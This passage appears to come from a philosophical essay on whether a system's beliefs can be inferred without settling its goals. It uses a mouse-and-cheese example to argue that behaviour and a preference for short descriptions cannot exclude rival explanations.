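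The remaining choice is to look for goals and beliefs at the same time, rather than settling one first. Rival explanations don't always disagree about both. The mouse that likes cheese and the perverse mouse that hates it have opposite goals, but each needs to keep track of where the cheese is. If all the acceptable explanations of a system agreed on what it was keeping track of, we could say that it knew this without deciding what it wanted. But the mouse that cares about nothing needn't have any beliefs about cheese, and another acceptable explanation is that the mouse goes towards the cheese only because it believes that doing anything else would lead to disaster. To get agreement, we would have to exclude these explanations, and neither the mouse's behaviour nor a preference for short descriptions is enough to exclude them.
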